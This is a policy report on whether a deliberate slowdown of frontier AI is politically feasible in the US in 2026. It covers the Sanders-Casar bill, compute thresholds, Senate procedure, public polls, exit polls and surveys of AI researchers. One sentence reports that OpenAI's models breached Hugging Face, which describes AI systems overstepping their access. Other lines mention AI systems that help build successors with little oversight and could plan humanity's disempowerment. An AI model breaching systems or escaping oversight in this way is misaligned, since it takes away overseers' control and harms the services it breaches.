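# Political feasibility and forecasts of a deliberate frontier AI slowdown

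## What a deliberate slowdown is and who could impose one

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of training them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the companies that do this work. A slowdown is any deliberate measure that delays advances in frontier AI. A pause is a slowdown that stops a defined activity, such as training, for a limited time or until some condition is met.

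Proposals for a deliberate slowdown reached the US Congress and the United Nations in 2026. On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled a bill to freeze development of the most advanced systems. Hours later, the chief executives of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down, as Scripps News reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The day before, President Donald Trump had told the UN General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation. The likelihood of a slowdown depends largely on which measure is meant, because different people have the power to impose each one.

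### Training, release and the compute threshold

Training produces a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, using a very large body of data. This usually takes weeks or months on thousands of specialized chips. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model. Release, often called deployment in bills, means giving people outside the company access to the model through a chat product, a programming interface or a download of its parameters.

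A company's staff can use a model after it is trained and before it is released. An order against release may therefore leave the developer free to use the model internally, including to help build the next one. At least one lawmaker is aware of this gap. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was rewriting her AI oversight bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

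A law that halts training has to define which models it covers, and nobody can measure what a model can do before it exists. Some bills therefore use a compute threshold, which is the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications, used in training above which a rule applies. The House version of the Sanders-Casar bill sets the threshold at 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) integer or floating-point operations, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Integer operations work on whole numbers, and floating-point operations work on numbers that a computer stores as digits plus an exponent. The threshold is a total for the whole training run, not the speed of computation.

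A common rule of thumb links that total to the size of a language model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. For each token, every parameter requires about two operations (one multiplication and one addition) when the model makes its prediction and about four more in the correction that follows, for a total of six. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those count. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 chips reach the threshold in about 29 days.

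The count is an imperfect proxy for capability. As engineers find more efficient methods, they can reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed threshold gradually misses models that its drafters meant to cover. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, applies only above 10²⁶ operations, ten times the Sanders-Casar threshold, according to a summary on Congress Docket. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the head of a new federal department would adjust the threshold every year, while S. 2938 allows another definition only if the Secretary of Energy writes a rule and Congress approves it.

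Other drafts attach duties to companies as well as to models. In its summary of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, Rep. Obernolte's office lists separate definitions for a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

Superintelligence is harder to define. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Accounts of the bill at its introduction, including the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), have only "exceeds". The summary's wording would cover a system that only matched human performance, but the other wording might not. Both versions also cover systems capable of planning the disempowerment of humanity. Trump has used the term differently,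 suggesting in September that people rename AI itself "super intelligence".

### Five forms of slowdown

| Form | What happens | Who can bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| Company pause | A developer stops or delays its own training or release | The company's executives and board, alone or together with rivals |
| Release restriction | A government order blocks, delays or limits access to a model that a company has already trained | The executive branch, under a new statute or a power it already holds |
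| Training halt by law | A statute forbids training above a compute threshold | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber without the president |
| International agreement | Several countries, including the United States and China, agree to slow | National leaders, plus the US Senate if the agreement is a treaty |
| Indirect slowing | Rules made for other purposes, such as power, land use, copyright or liability, slow AI as well | Local boards, state legislatures, regulators, courts and Congress |

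A company can pause without legislation, and its management can start or end the pause in a day. A company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors. Several developers have said they would halt or pause if their systems became hard to operate safely or advanced faster than their safeguards. In September, Sanders's office cited those statements and complained that no company had taken meaningful steps to honor them, as MeriTalk reported in *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

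The Trump administration's stated policy on model releases is voluntary for developers. In June 2026, the president signed an order that set up a process for developers to share frontier models with the government before public release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release. A president could change either order without Congress. Trahan's FRONTIER Act would create a statutory power to intervene on models that pose catastrophic risk.

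A training halt by law restricts developers the most because it prevents them from creating a model at all. The Sanders-Casar bill would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system during its pause. State legislatures could try a similar halt within their own borders, although a developer might train elsewhere. Congress could also preempt state laws by passing a federal law that overrides them on the same subject. Trahan's rewrite would preempt only state AI laws less stringent than her own. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress, and Democrats will hold 30 governorships after the November elections.

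An international agreement addresses the objection that American restraint would hand the lead to China, but it requires the consent of foreign governments. Congress can press for one, as the Sanders-Casar bill would by directing the United States to seek agreements against superintelligence, but the president still has to negotiate it. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of voting senators. Presidents can make less formal agreements without that vote, but a successor can abandon them more easily.

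Indirect slowing differs from the other kinds because the officials who cause it may have no view about AI. A county can delay a computing site by refusing a power line or a building permit. The most direct case is a data center moratorium, a temporary state or local halt to approving or building large data centers. Some proposals only partly fit this category. S. 4214, which reached the U.S. Congress in March 2026, would halt new data centers nationwide until an AI safety law passes, so it restricts construction but its declared aim is safety. Existing data centers would keep running, along with any training under way in them.

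These forms can be combined. The Sanders-Casar bill would impose a training halt, require federal approval before deployment and mandate negotiations with other countries. Its ban on superintelligence has no end date, so the bill goes beyond a pause.

### How a US bill becomes law

Any new federal statute, whether it restricts releases or halts training, has to pass both the House and the Senate in identical words. *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes the steps. A member introduces the bill, and the chamber refers it to a committee. The committee's chair, always a member of the majority party, decides which bills receive attention. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, so most of the filtering happens at this stage, without a recorded vote. If the chair takes up a bill, the committee may hold hearings,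 then amends the bill and votes by simple majority whether to send it to the full chamber.

The Sanders-Casar bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Some incoming Democratic committee leaders were lobbying in November against a special House panel on AI to protect their committees' jurisdiction, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

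In the House, majority leaders choose which bills reach the floor. They can use a fast procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, forbids amendments and requires two-thirds of those voting, or a tailored procedure that requires only a simple majority. In the Senate, no rule lets a simple majority end debate on a bill, so opponents can filibuster, which means delaying or preventing the final vote. Ending debate requires a separate vote, called cloture, which since 1975 has needed three-fifths of all senators, or 60 of 100, according to the U.S. Senate's *About Filibusters and Cloture*. Opponents can block a bill without continuing to speak, as long as its supporters lack 60 votes.

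Once both chambers agree on a text, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. A vetoed bill becomes law only if two-thirds of each chamber votes to override the veto. Congress has overridden only about 4% of presidential vetoes since 1789.

The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. On a bill that every Democrat supported, they would need four Republican senators to end debate. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 67 senators and 290 representatives, which means 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House. Party unity is itself doubtful, as the political scientist Gregory Wawro warned in an interview with Greene (2026), for *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*

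A simple majority of senators could in effect remove the 60-vote rule, but as of December 1, 2026, Democrats still disagreed about whether to try. Even without the rule, Trump could veto a slowdown bill until his term ends in January 2029, so enacting one before then would require his consent or many Republican votes to override him. Sponsors can make a veto politically harder by attaching their measure to a bill the president badly wants. In November, members of both parties were trying to pass restrictions on chip exports this way, by attaching them to the annual defense bill.

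Bills that have not become law expire at the end of each two-year Congress. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, so the Sanders-Casar bill will have to be reintroduced unless it becomes law before then.

### The main events of 2026

The sequence began in June with a US export-control order, which limits what technology may go to foreigners. In July, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, AI company leaders called for a slowdown, and the bill to ban superintelligence came on September 23. Democrats won the House in the November 3 midterm elections. They also won the Senate, as PBS News reported in *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026).

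### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys can show that most people, or most researchers, say they favor a pause, but respondents give up nothing by saying so. Pollsters therefore also try to measure salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or set priorities. If support is broad but salience is low, a legislator can ignore the majority at little risk.

Some legislative actions are stronger evidence of support than others. Introducing a bill takes one willing member, while a committee vote needs a willing chair and a majority. A Senate cloture vote shows whether a coalition large enough to legislate exists. Similarly, a training run that a company's managers stopped is better evidence than a promise to stop one.

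Legal analysis can establish whether an existing statute would let a president block a model release, which matters greatly when new legislation faces a likely veto. Whether a president would want to do so and whether a court would allow it are separate questions.

Past disasters show how a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that pushes an issue onto the political agenda, has led to new law, and how long that took. For AI, the case of interest is a trigger, an event or finding that could turn support for a pause into a decision to impose one. But there are few historical cases, and the well-known ones are mostly those in which governments acted, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often a harm leads to a law.

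Forecasts show what people expect, but only about the event defined in the resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a forecast question or market resolves "yes". For example, a question about whether Congress will ban training above 10²⁵ operations would resolve "no" even in a year when an executive order kept a finished model off the market for months.

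## Polls on slowing AI and how much the issue moves votes

In a poll from September 24 to 28, 2026, by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Around eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

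A week earlier, from September 16 to 18, the polling company YouGov had surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS News about slowing AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most respondents wanted AI development to slow down and very few wanted it to stop completely. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more respondents worried that people would use models to harm others. Yet most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Since most of the same sample wanted a slowdown, some respondents must have held both views. Those views are compatible if an agreement slows China too, but they conflict if the United States pauses alone.

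Neither poll shows support for a particular measure. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want a halt to training, safety tests before release, help for displaced workers or just less AI in schools. "Slow down" is closer to a policy, but it doesn't specify which activity would stop, for how long or on whose orders. CBS's respondents said companies and government share responsibility for managing AI, and more wanted the government to restrict AI development than to promote it.

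### How wording changes the answer

The simplest poll question is whether AI is moving too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. YouGov (2026) asked Americans a version of it for *The Economist* in late spring. Fox News asked registered voters another version in January. Its article *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* describes that poll, and RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the exact percentages.

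In other questions, respondents choose between caution and speed, usually in the context of competition with a rival country. Fox News asked one in December 2025 (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked another in July 2024. Public Citizen, a consumer group that favors regulation, included it in a collection of polls, *AI Polling Memo* (2026).

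| What respondents considered | Pollster and date | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 24–28, 2026 | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Los Angeles Times |
| Whether AI is advancing too quickly | Economist/YouGov, May 29–June 1, 2026 | 65% too quickly, 22% about right, 1% too slowly | YouGov |
| Whether the use of AI is moving too quickly | Fox News, January 2026 | 59% too quickly, 33% right pace, 6% too slowly | RealClearPolling |
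| Whether to slow AI development or stop it | CBS/YouGov, September 16–18, 2026 | Most would slow it, very few would stop it | CBS News |
| Careful development to manage risks to the US, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | Fox News, December 2025 | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid | Balara |
| A controlled approach that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, or moving as fast as possible | Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, July 2024 | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans prefer the controlled approach | Public Citizen |
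| Whether the US must develop AI faster than China | CBS/YouGov, September 16–18, 2026 | Most think so | CBS News |

The questions about pace produced similar answers, and chance explains some of the differences. For a random sample of n people, the margin of error on a share near one half, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

margin ≈ 0.98 ÷ √n

The margin of error for 2,051 respondents is 2.2 percentage points. CBS reported 2.5 because weighting a sample to match the population adds some uncertainty. When two polls each have a margin of 2.5 points, the margin on the difference between them is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5 points. The one-point gap between AP-NORC and YouGov is well within that margin. The six-point gap between YouGov and Fox News is probably real, but it has several possible causes. Fox asked about the *use* of AI while YouGov asked about its advance, Fox interviewed only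 registered voters, and the polls were more than four months apart. YouGov itself recorded 71% on a similar question in early May, three weeks before it recorded 65%, so one pollster's results can differ by several points after a slight change in wording or date.

Neither of the forced-choice questions produced a majority for speed, even though both mentioned China. But both presented caution as good for national security. Fox described the careful option as managing risks to the United States, and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute described its version as keeping weapons out of enemy hands, so respondents could choose caution without giving anything up to China. A harder question would be whether American companies should stop training new models even if Chinese companies continued. The CBS result on outpacing China suggests that support would fall, but not by how much.

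None of the questions in the table mentions a pause on training or a ban on superintelligence. All of the respondents were Americans, so their answers don't measure opinion in China or Europe, whose governments would have to join any international agreement.

Polls on regulation find majorities of about the same size. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens from February 17 to March 20, 2026, and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that in August, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Many people who want stricter rules may not want AI to advance more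 slowly, or may not have thought about whether the rules would slow it.

### The trend since 2023

Americans already had doubts about AI regulation in 2023, when 39% of voters told Fox News they were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly. The figure was 36% in January 2026, according to RealClearPolling. That change is small enough to be sampling error. The 2024 result in the table also suggests that a large bipartisan majority preferred caution well before AI became a prominent campaign subject.

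The share of Americans who expect AI to hurt them has changed more. In March 2026, 55% told Quinnipiac University's pollsters that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points since April 2025, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that more people started using AI over the same period, so wider use has not reassured the public as a whole. Rutgers University found that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Nearly half of daily users said they were worried.

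The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* describes research in which the share of people who said AI made them feel worried fell over three years, to around four in ten. In that research, 42% of voters expected AI to be more helpful and 39% expected it to be more harmful. In the Annenberg survey, only 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, while 42% expected a negative one. The two surveys asked about different things, and a person can expect AI to be helpful to her but bad for the country. Still, the mixed results are a reason not to describe fear of AI as rising steadily since 2023.

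The party gap is also hard to measure. In the YouGov poll that ended on June 1, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's late-September poll, the gap was several times as wide. Trump's opposition to slowing AI may have influenced some Republicans, but the two pollsters used different questions and samples, and the summer's incidents happened between the two polls. Rutgers tracked a single question, whether people were confident that AI would act in the public interest. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share who were confident fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while the overall level barely changed.

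Age does not reliably predict views on AI either. Adults under 30 were more concerned than those over 60 in the AP-NORC poll, but Fox News found in January that voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to think AI was moving too fast. In CBS's poll, views did not closely track age or party.

### What salience is and how pollsters measure it

Whether these opinions would cost a legislator votes depends on their salience, and a simple model of voting shows how salience differs from opinion. Suppose a voter compares candidates A and B on a number of issues. On each issue *i* she gives each candidate a score, *s*, for how well that candidate's position suits her, and she multiplies the difference by a weight, *w*, for how much the issue matters to her. She votes for A if

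Σ *wᵢ* × [*sᵢ*(A) − *sᵢ*(B)] > 0

where Σ means adding up over all the issues. The weight *wᵢ* is the salience of issue *i*. A question about whether AI is developing too fast bears only on the scores.

An issue may not affect how people vote because they give it little weight, or because they see no difference between the candidates' positions on it, whether or not one exists. The second reason matters for AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on the subject, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Even among Democrats and Republicans, only about half thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. Although 67% disapproved of Trump's performance on AI, he was not on the ballot in November.

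Pollsters cannot observe how much weight voters give each issue, so they use several rough substitutes. The oldest is to ask people to name the most important issue facing the country. Since each person gives one answer, the shares add up to 100%, and a war or a rise in prices can push AI down the list without anyone caring less about it. In October 2026, only 3% of voters in an NBC News poll chose AI data centers as the most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Because the option referred to data centers, the 3% may leave out voters whose main worry was AI itself.

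An issue that few voters rank first can still matter in a close race. If 3% of voters care about one issue above all others and would otherwise split evenly, a candidate who wins all of them gains three points on her opponent. But this can only happen if the candidates differ on the issue and those voters know it.

An AP-NORC survey before the election put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). A separate poll found that 72% opposed an AI data center in their community. Marquette University's poll of Wisconsin voters also found strong opposition to data centers, but voters ranked the subject below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

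Pollsters can instead ask people to rate each issue separately. These ratings tend to run high because respondents can call every issue very important. The eight in ten people who want the government to keep AI under human control were answering this kind of question. Their answers are good evidence that hardly anyone dismisses the goal, but not that people would give up anything for it.

### The exit poll of November 2026

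Exit polls are closer to actual voting behavior because they reach people who have voted or are about to. In 2026 the research firm SSRS ran a single survey for the Associated Press and six television news organizations, including NBC, CBS and Fox. According to Boston 25 News' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll*, SSRS planned to interview about 75,000 voters online and by phone before the polls closed, and about 25,000 more in person at polling places in 15 states. Most of the online and phone group would be drawn at random from voter files or from a panel of regular respondents. SSRS then combined the two samples. Results that NBC and CBS published under their own names therefore come from the same survey and do not independently confirm each other.

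*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that in NBC's release, 23% of voters called the subject "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a "major" factor (56% in total). SSRS found that 76% of respondents said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

Accounts differ on what "the subject" was. Nazzaro and Frazin wrote that voters were judging "data centers", while CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) refers to "AI data centers". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) refers to "AI and data centers". That wording fits Head Topics' *FOX News Voter Poll 2026 Launches New Multi-Network Election Research*, which lists artificial intelligence and data centers as one factor alongside the cost of living, immigration enforcement, corruption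 and the war in Iran.

Survey researchers call a question like this double-barreled because it covers two subjects but allows only one answer. A voter who said "major factor" may have been thinking of a building site near her home, her electricity bill, her job or the risk that people will lose control of AI. The share of voters who had AI itself in mind could in principle be anywhere from zero to 56%.

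Voters who call the subject crucial may not want a pause, for two other reasons. Some may want a data center for the tax revenue, and others may fear advanced AI but prefer audits or legal liability to a halt in training.

The survey supports a firmer conclusion about data centers. If SSRS asked the same voters both questions, at least 32% of them (56 + 76 − 100) called the subject a crucial or major factor and also opposed a data center nearby. We can't calculate a similar minimum for a pause, because neither question mentioned one.

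People often oppose data centers for reasons that have little to do with how capable AI becomes. According to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, local critics complain of noise, lower property values, heavy water use and higher utility bills. The same broadcast put opposition at 49% early in 2026 and 61% by the summer. In another poll, described by RealClearPolling, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern as AI improves, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job loss. A moratorium on construction would address these complaints directly, but a pause on training would do so only if it reduced demand for new data centers.

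### Shallow support or a new voting issue

One reading of these numbers is that support for slowing AI is broad but shallow, and the exit poll contains good evidence for this. Voters told SSRS that the economy was the most important issue, followed by the state of democracy, and about nine in ten counted corruption and the cost of living as factors in their vote, according to CBS News (2026). Only 56% said the same of AI and data centers. Most Republican voters opposed a data center in their area and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. In the model's terms, they had an opinion on the issue, but it weighed less than their other reasons for choosing a party.

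Operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* before the election that messages against data centers were performing poorly, and Democrats who featured the subject in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not. Public feeling about AI is also milder than the word "backlash" implies. In a spring YouGov (2026) poll, 1,099 adults could choose several words to describe how they felt about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned".

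Reason, a libertarian magazine that favors data centers, argues instead that AI is becoming a voting issue and that the usual measures are slow to show it. Hardly anyone would have named data centers as the top issue in 2024, so 3% is a sharp rise. Voters object to the facilities mainly because they expect higher electricity prices, so some of the anger may appear in polls as concern about the cost of living. And if candidates in both parties turned against data centers, Democrats could not gain by advertising their opposition, which would explain their poor results even if voters cared a great deal. In that case, the bracketed term in the model shrinks to zero. This explanation is plausible but hard to check, since campaigns may also have run such ads mostly in races that were already hard to win.

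Politicians' behavior gives this reading some support. Texas governor Greg Abbott promoted his state as the "epicenter" of AI development, then said in 2026 that it would stop issuing new permits for data centers. He presumably thought the issue could lose him votes. Almost all local ballot measures against data centers also passed, although a voter can support one without changing her choice of candidate.

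It is less certain that this carries over to frontier AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers stand for wider fears of losing jobs and livelihoods to AI, along with rising energy prices. If he is right, a politician who only regulated construction would leave much of the anger unaddressed. But the Foundation for American Innovation's research suggests that those wider fears are mostly economic. When it asked voters whether they worried more about economic disruption or AI falling out of human control, they leaned toward economic disruption.

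Lau and colleagues reasonably conclude from the exit poll that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy, though the shape of that mandate remains unclear. There is fairly good evidence that data centers affected votes in 2026, but almost none that a candidate would lose votes by opposing a pause on training. A member of Congress could satisfy most of the voters in these polls with rules on electricity prices and safety testing, without ever voting to slow frontier AI.

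Pollsters could reduce the uncertainty with a split-sample experiment, asking a random half of respondents how much "data centers" affected their vote and the other half how much "the development of advanced AI" did. The difference between the two halves would show how much of the 56% was about AI itself. Pollsters could then ask all respondents about a specific proposal, such as a one-year halt to training above a compute threshold, with and without China's participation. To measure salience, they could describe pairs of candidates who differed on the halt and on other issues, such as taxes or health care, and see how often the halt changed respondents' choice.

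## Surveys and statements of AI researchers, officials and lawmakers

AI researchers are more divided than the public about slowing AI down. In the largest surveys, about a third of researchers preferred slower progress, at least as many preferred faster progress, and most of the rest liked the current speed. Open letters can give a different impression because their organizers count the people who signed but not those who declined. A survey sent to a defined list of people at least lets readers see how many didn't answer.

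### How fast researchers want AI to advance

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, it looked up everyone who had published in six such venues in 2022, found email addresses for 92% of them, and offered $50 for taking part. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.

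Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, and 675 answered the one about how fast AI would have to advance worldwide over the following five years for them to feel "most optimistic for humanity's future". They were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026), the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%. It analyzed 1,580 responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

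| Preferred pace of AI progress | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | about 25% |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 29% |
| Somewhat or much faster | 38.4% | 34% |

In 2023, 38.4% of the 675 respondents wanted faster progress and 34.7% wanted slower progress. The margin of error on that 3.7-point lead is about six points, so the two groups may have been equally large. By December 2024, each group stood at 34%. The share who wanted much slower progress had nearly doubled, but the total for slower progress had not grown. Some researchers who already preferred a slower pace may have come to want a much slower one, but there is no sign that other researchers were starting to favor slower progress.

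Only a third of researchers chose a slower pace, even though they were told to assume that all projects would slow equally, which removes the objection that a cautious company or country would fall behind. The question didn't mention laws or treaties, so a researcher could feel more optimistic about a slower world and still oppose a government order to bring it about.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers disagreed about the pace of AI development but broadly agreed on safety research, which includes work on making models easier to understand and on finding their risks. In 2023, 70% wanted society to give safety research more priority than it had, and in the later survey 72% did.

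Supporters of a halt often cite the same surveys for their estimates of risk. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide halt led by the United States and China. In support, they note that 38% of respondents in 2023 saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. This is good evidence that many researchers see a serious danger, but it doesn't show that they want a halt. In December 2024, 51% gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. If 34% wanted slower progress, at least 17% (51 − 34) saw that much risk but did not prefer a slower pace.

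One possible reason is that many of their worries have remedies other than delay. For example, a government could require labels on synthetic video without delaying any training runs. In the later survey, 83% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, while 46% had the same concern about a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words.

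### The researchers who did not answer

A response rate of 10% leaves a lot of room for error. If *r* is the response rate, *p* the share of respondents who want slower progress and *q* the share among everyone who did not respond, the true share is

*r* × *p* + (1 − *r*) × *q*

Only 10% of the invited researchers responded, and 34% of those wanted slower progress, so the share among all invited researchers depends mostly on the non-respondents, whose views nobody knows. If 24% of the non-respondents wanted slower progress, the overall share would be 25%. If 44% did, it would be 43%. For a majority of all invited researchers to favor slowing, about 52% of the non-respondents would have to favor it, 18 points more than among respondents. That is possible but would need some explanation, especially since researchers who worry about AI seem, if anything, more likely to answer a questionnaire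 about its future. Inviting more researchers would not remove the bias if the same kinds of people kept ignoring the invitations.

AI Impacts could check for some differences between the people who took part in its survey and those who didn't. In 2023, researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited. But among those who did, 59.0% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 57.8% of all participants, so their lower participation probably made little difference to that result. The $50 payment should also have attracted some people with no special interest in the subject.

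A more serious gap is that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the companies that train frontier models, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. The survey may therefore provide little information about the people who would have to carry out a pause.

Self-selected respondents can differ greatly from a broader sample. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. Before the event, the median attendee put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at around 50%, while the median in the 2023 survey of researchers was 5%. The two questions differed slightly, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys, but most of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

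### Researchers' views after the summer of 2026

Both AI Impacts surveys predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed researchers' minds. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online from October 1 to 9, 2026, and that almost 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently about the same survey, reports that more than half favored either slowing or stopping frontier AI. Together, the figures imply that more than one in ten wanted it to stop.

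This may be an early sign that researchers' views have shifted, but it is weak evidence. Even if the 103 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about ten points, which is larger than the difference between 34% and 40%. Cybernews also drew on a broader group than AI Impacts did, because it accepted people who had only contributed to preprints, which have not yet been peer-reviewed. About 49% of the respondents expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run, and 29% expected a bad one.

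Individual researchers have become much more alarmed in their public statements. In November, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, as "scared, sad, and angry" because he now expects AI to start rapidly improving itself in 2027. The magazine cautioned that he and the others it quoted belong to a small circle and that many of their premises are hotly contested.

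It also named the evidence that had influenced them most, a November 5 report by the research group METR. Four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Cybernews finished its survey almost a month before the report came out, so the report could not have influenced the results.

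### Foreign policy experts and officials

The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, emailed its members and a network of partner institutes a survey about what they expected to happen by 2035. Brandt and Segal report the results in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. The survey received 362 responses from April 30 to June 16, 2026, of which 237 covered every section. The council gives no response rate and does not claim that the sample is representative. Of the respondents who described themselves, 84% were based in North America and 41% were 65 or older.

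Respondents used a slider to predict how coherent AI governance would be, where full coherence meant that all major countries followed common, enforceable rules. More than 80% answered in the lower half of the scale, and the median was 29 out of 100. An enforced international slowdown would need nearly full coherence, so most of these experts would presumably consider one unlikely by 2035. Only 5% believed that domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI.

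More than 70% of respondents to the CFR survey thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and 9% thought it would have minimal effect. In a shorter article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal describe this result as 70% calling an accident the most likely trigger for change. The full results support a narrower claim, because respondents judged what effect each of several events would have if it happened and did not choose the most likely one. More coherent rules might not slow AI, since countries could agree on common safety tests and continue developing AI at full speed.

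The published results include no question on whether AI *should* slow down. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology panel of 272 experts, including policy advisers, who rated 24 kinds of risk over three anonymous rounds in late 2025. The findings it describes include no such question either. They show which harms the experts feared, but not whether they would accept a delay to avoid them.

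Fewer than 30 of the council's respondents said they worked for a national government, too few to show what officials think. The evidence from local government is better. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) and found that most supported government oversight of AI, with stronger support among Democrats. Local officials control building permits for data centers but have no say over a national training halt.

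### Open letters and parliamentary declarations

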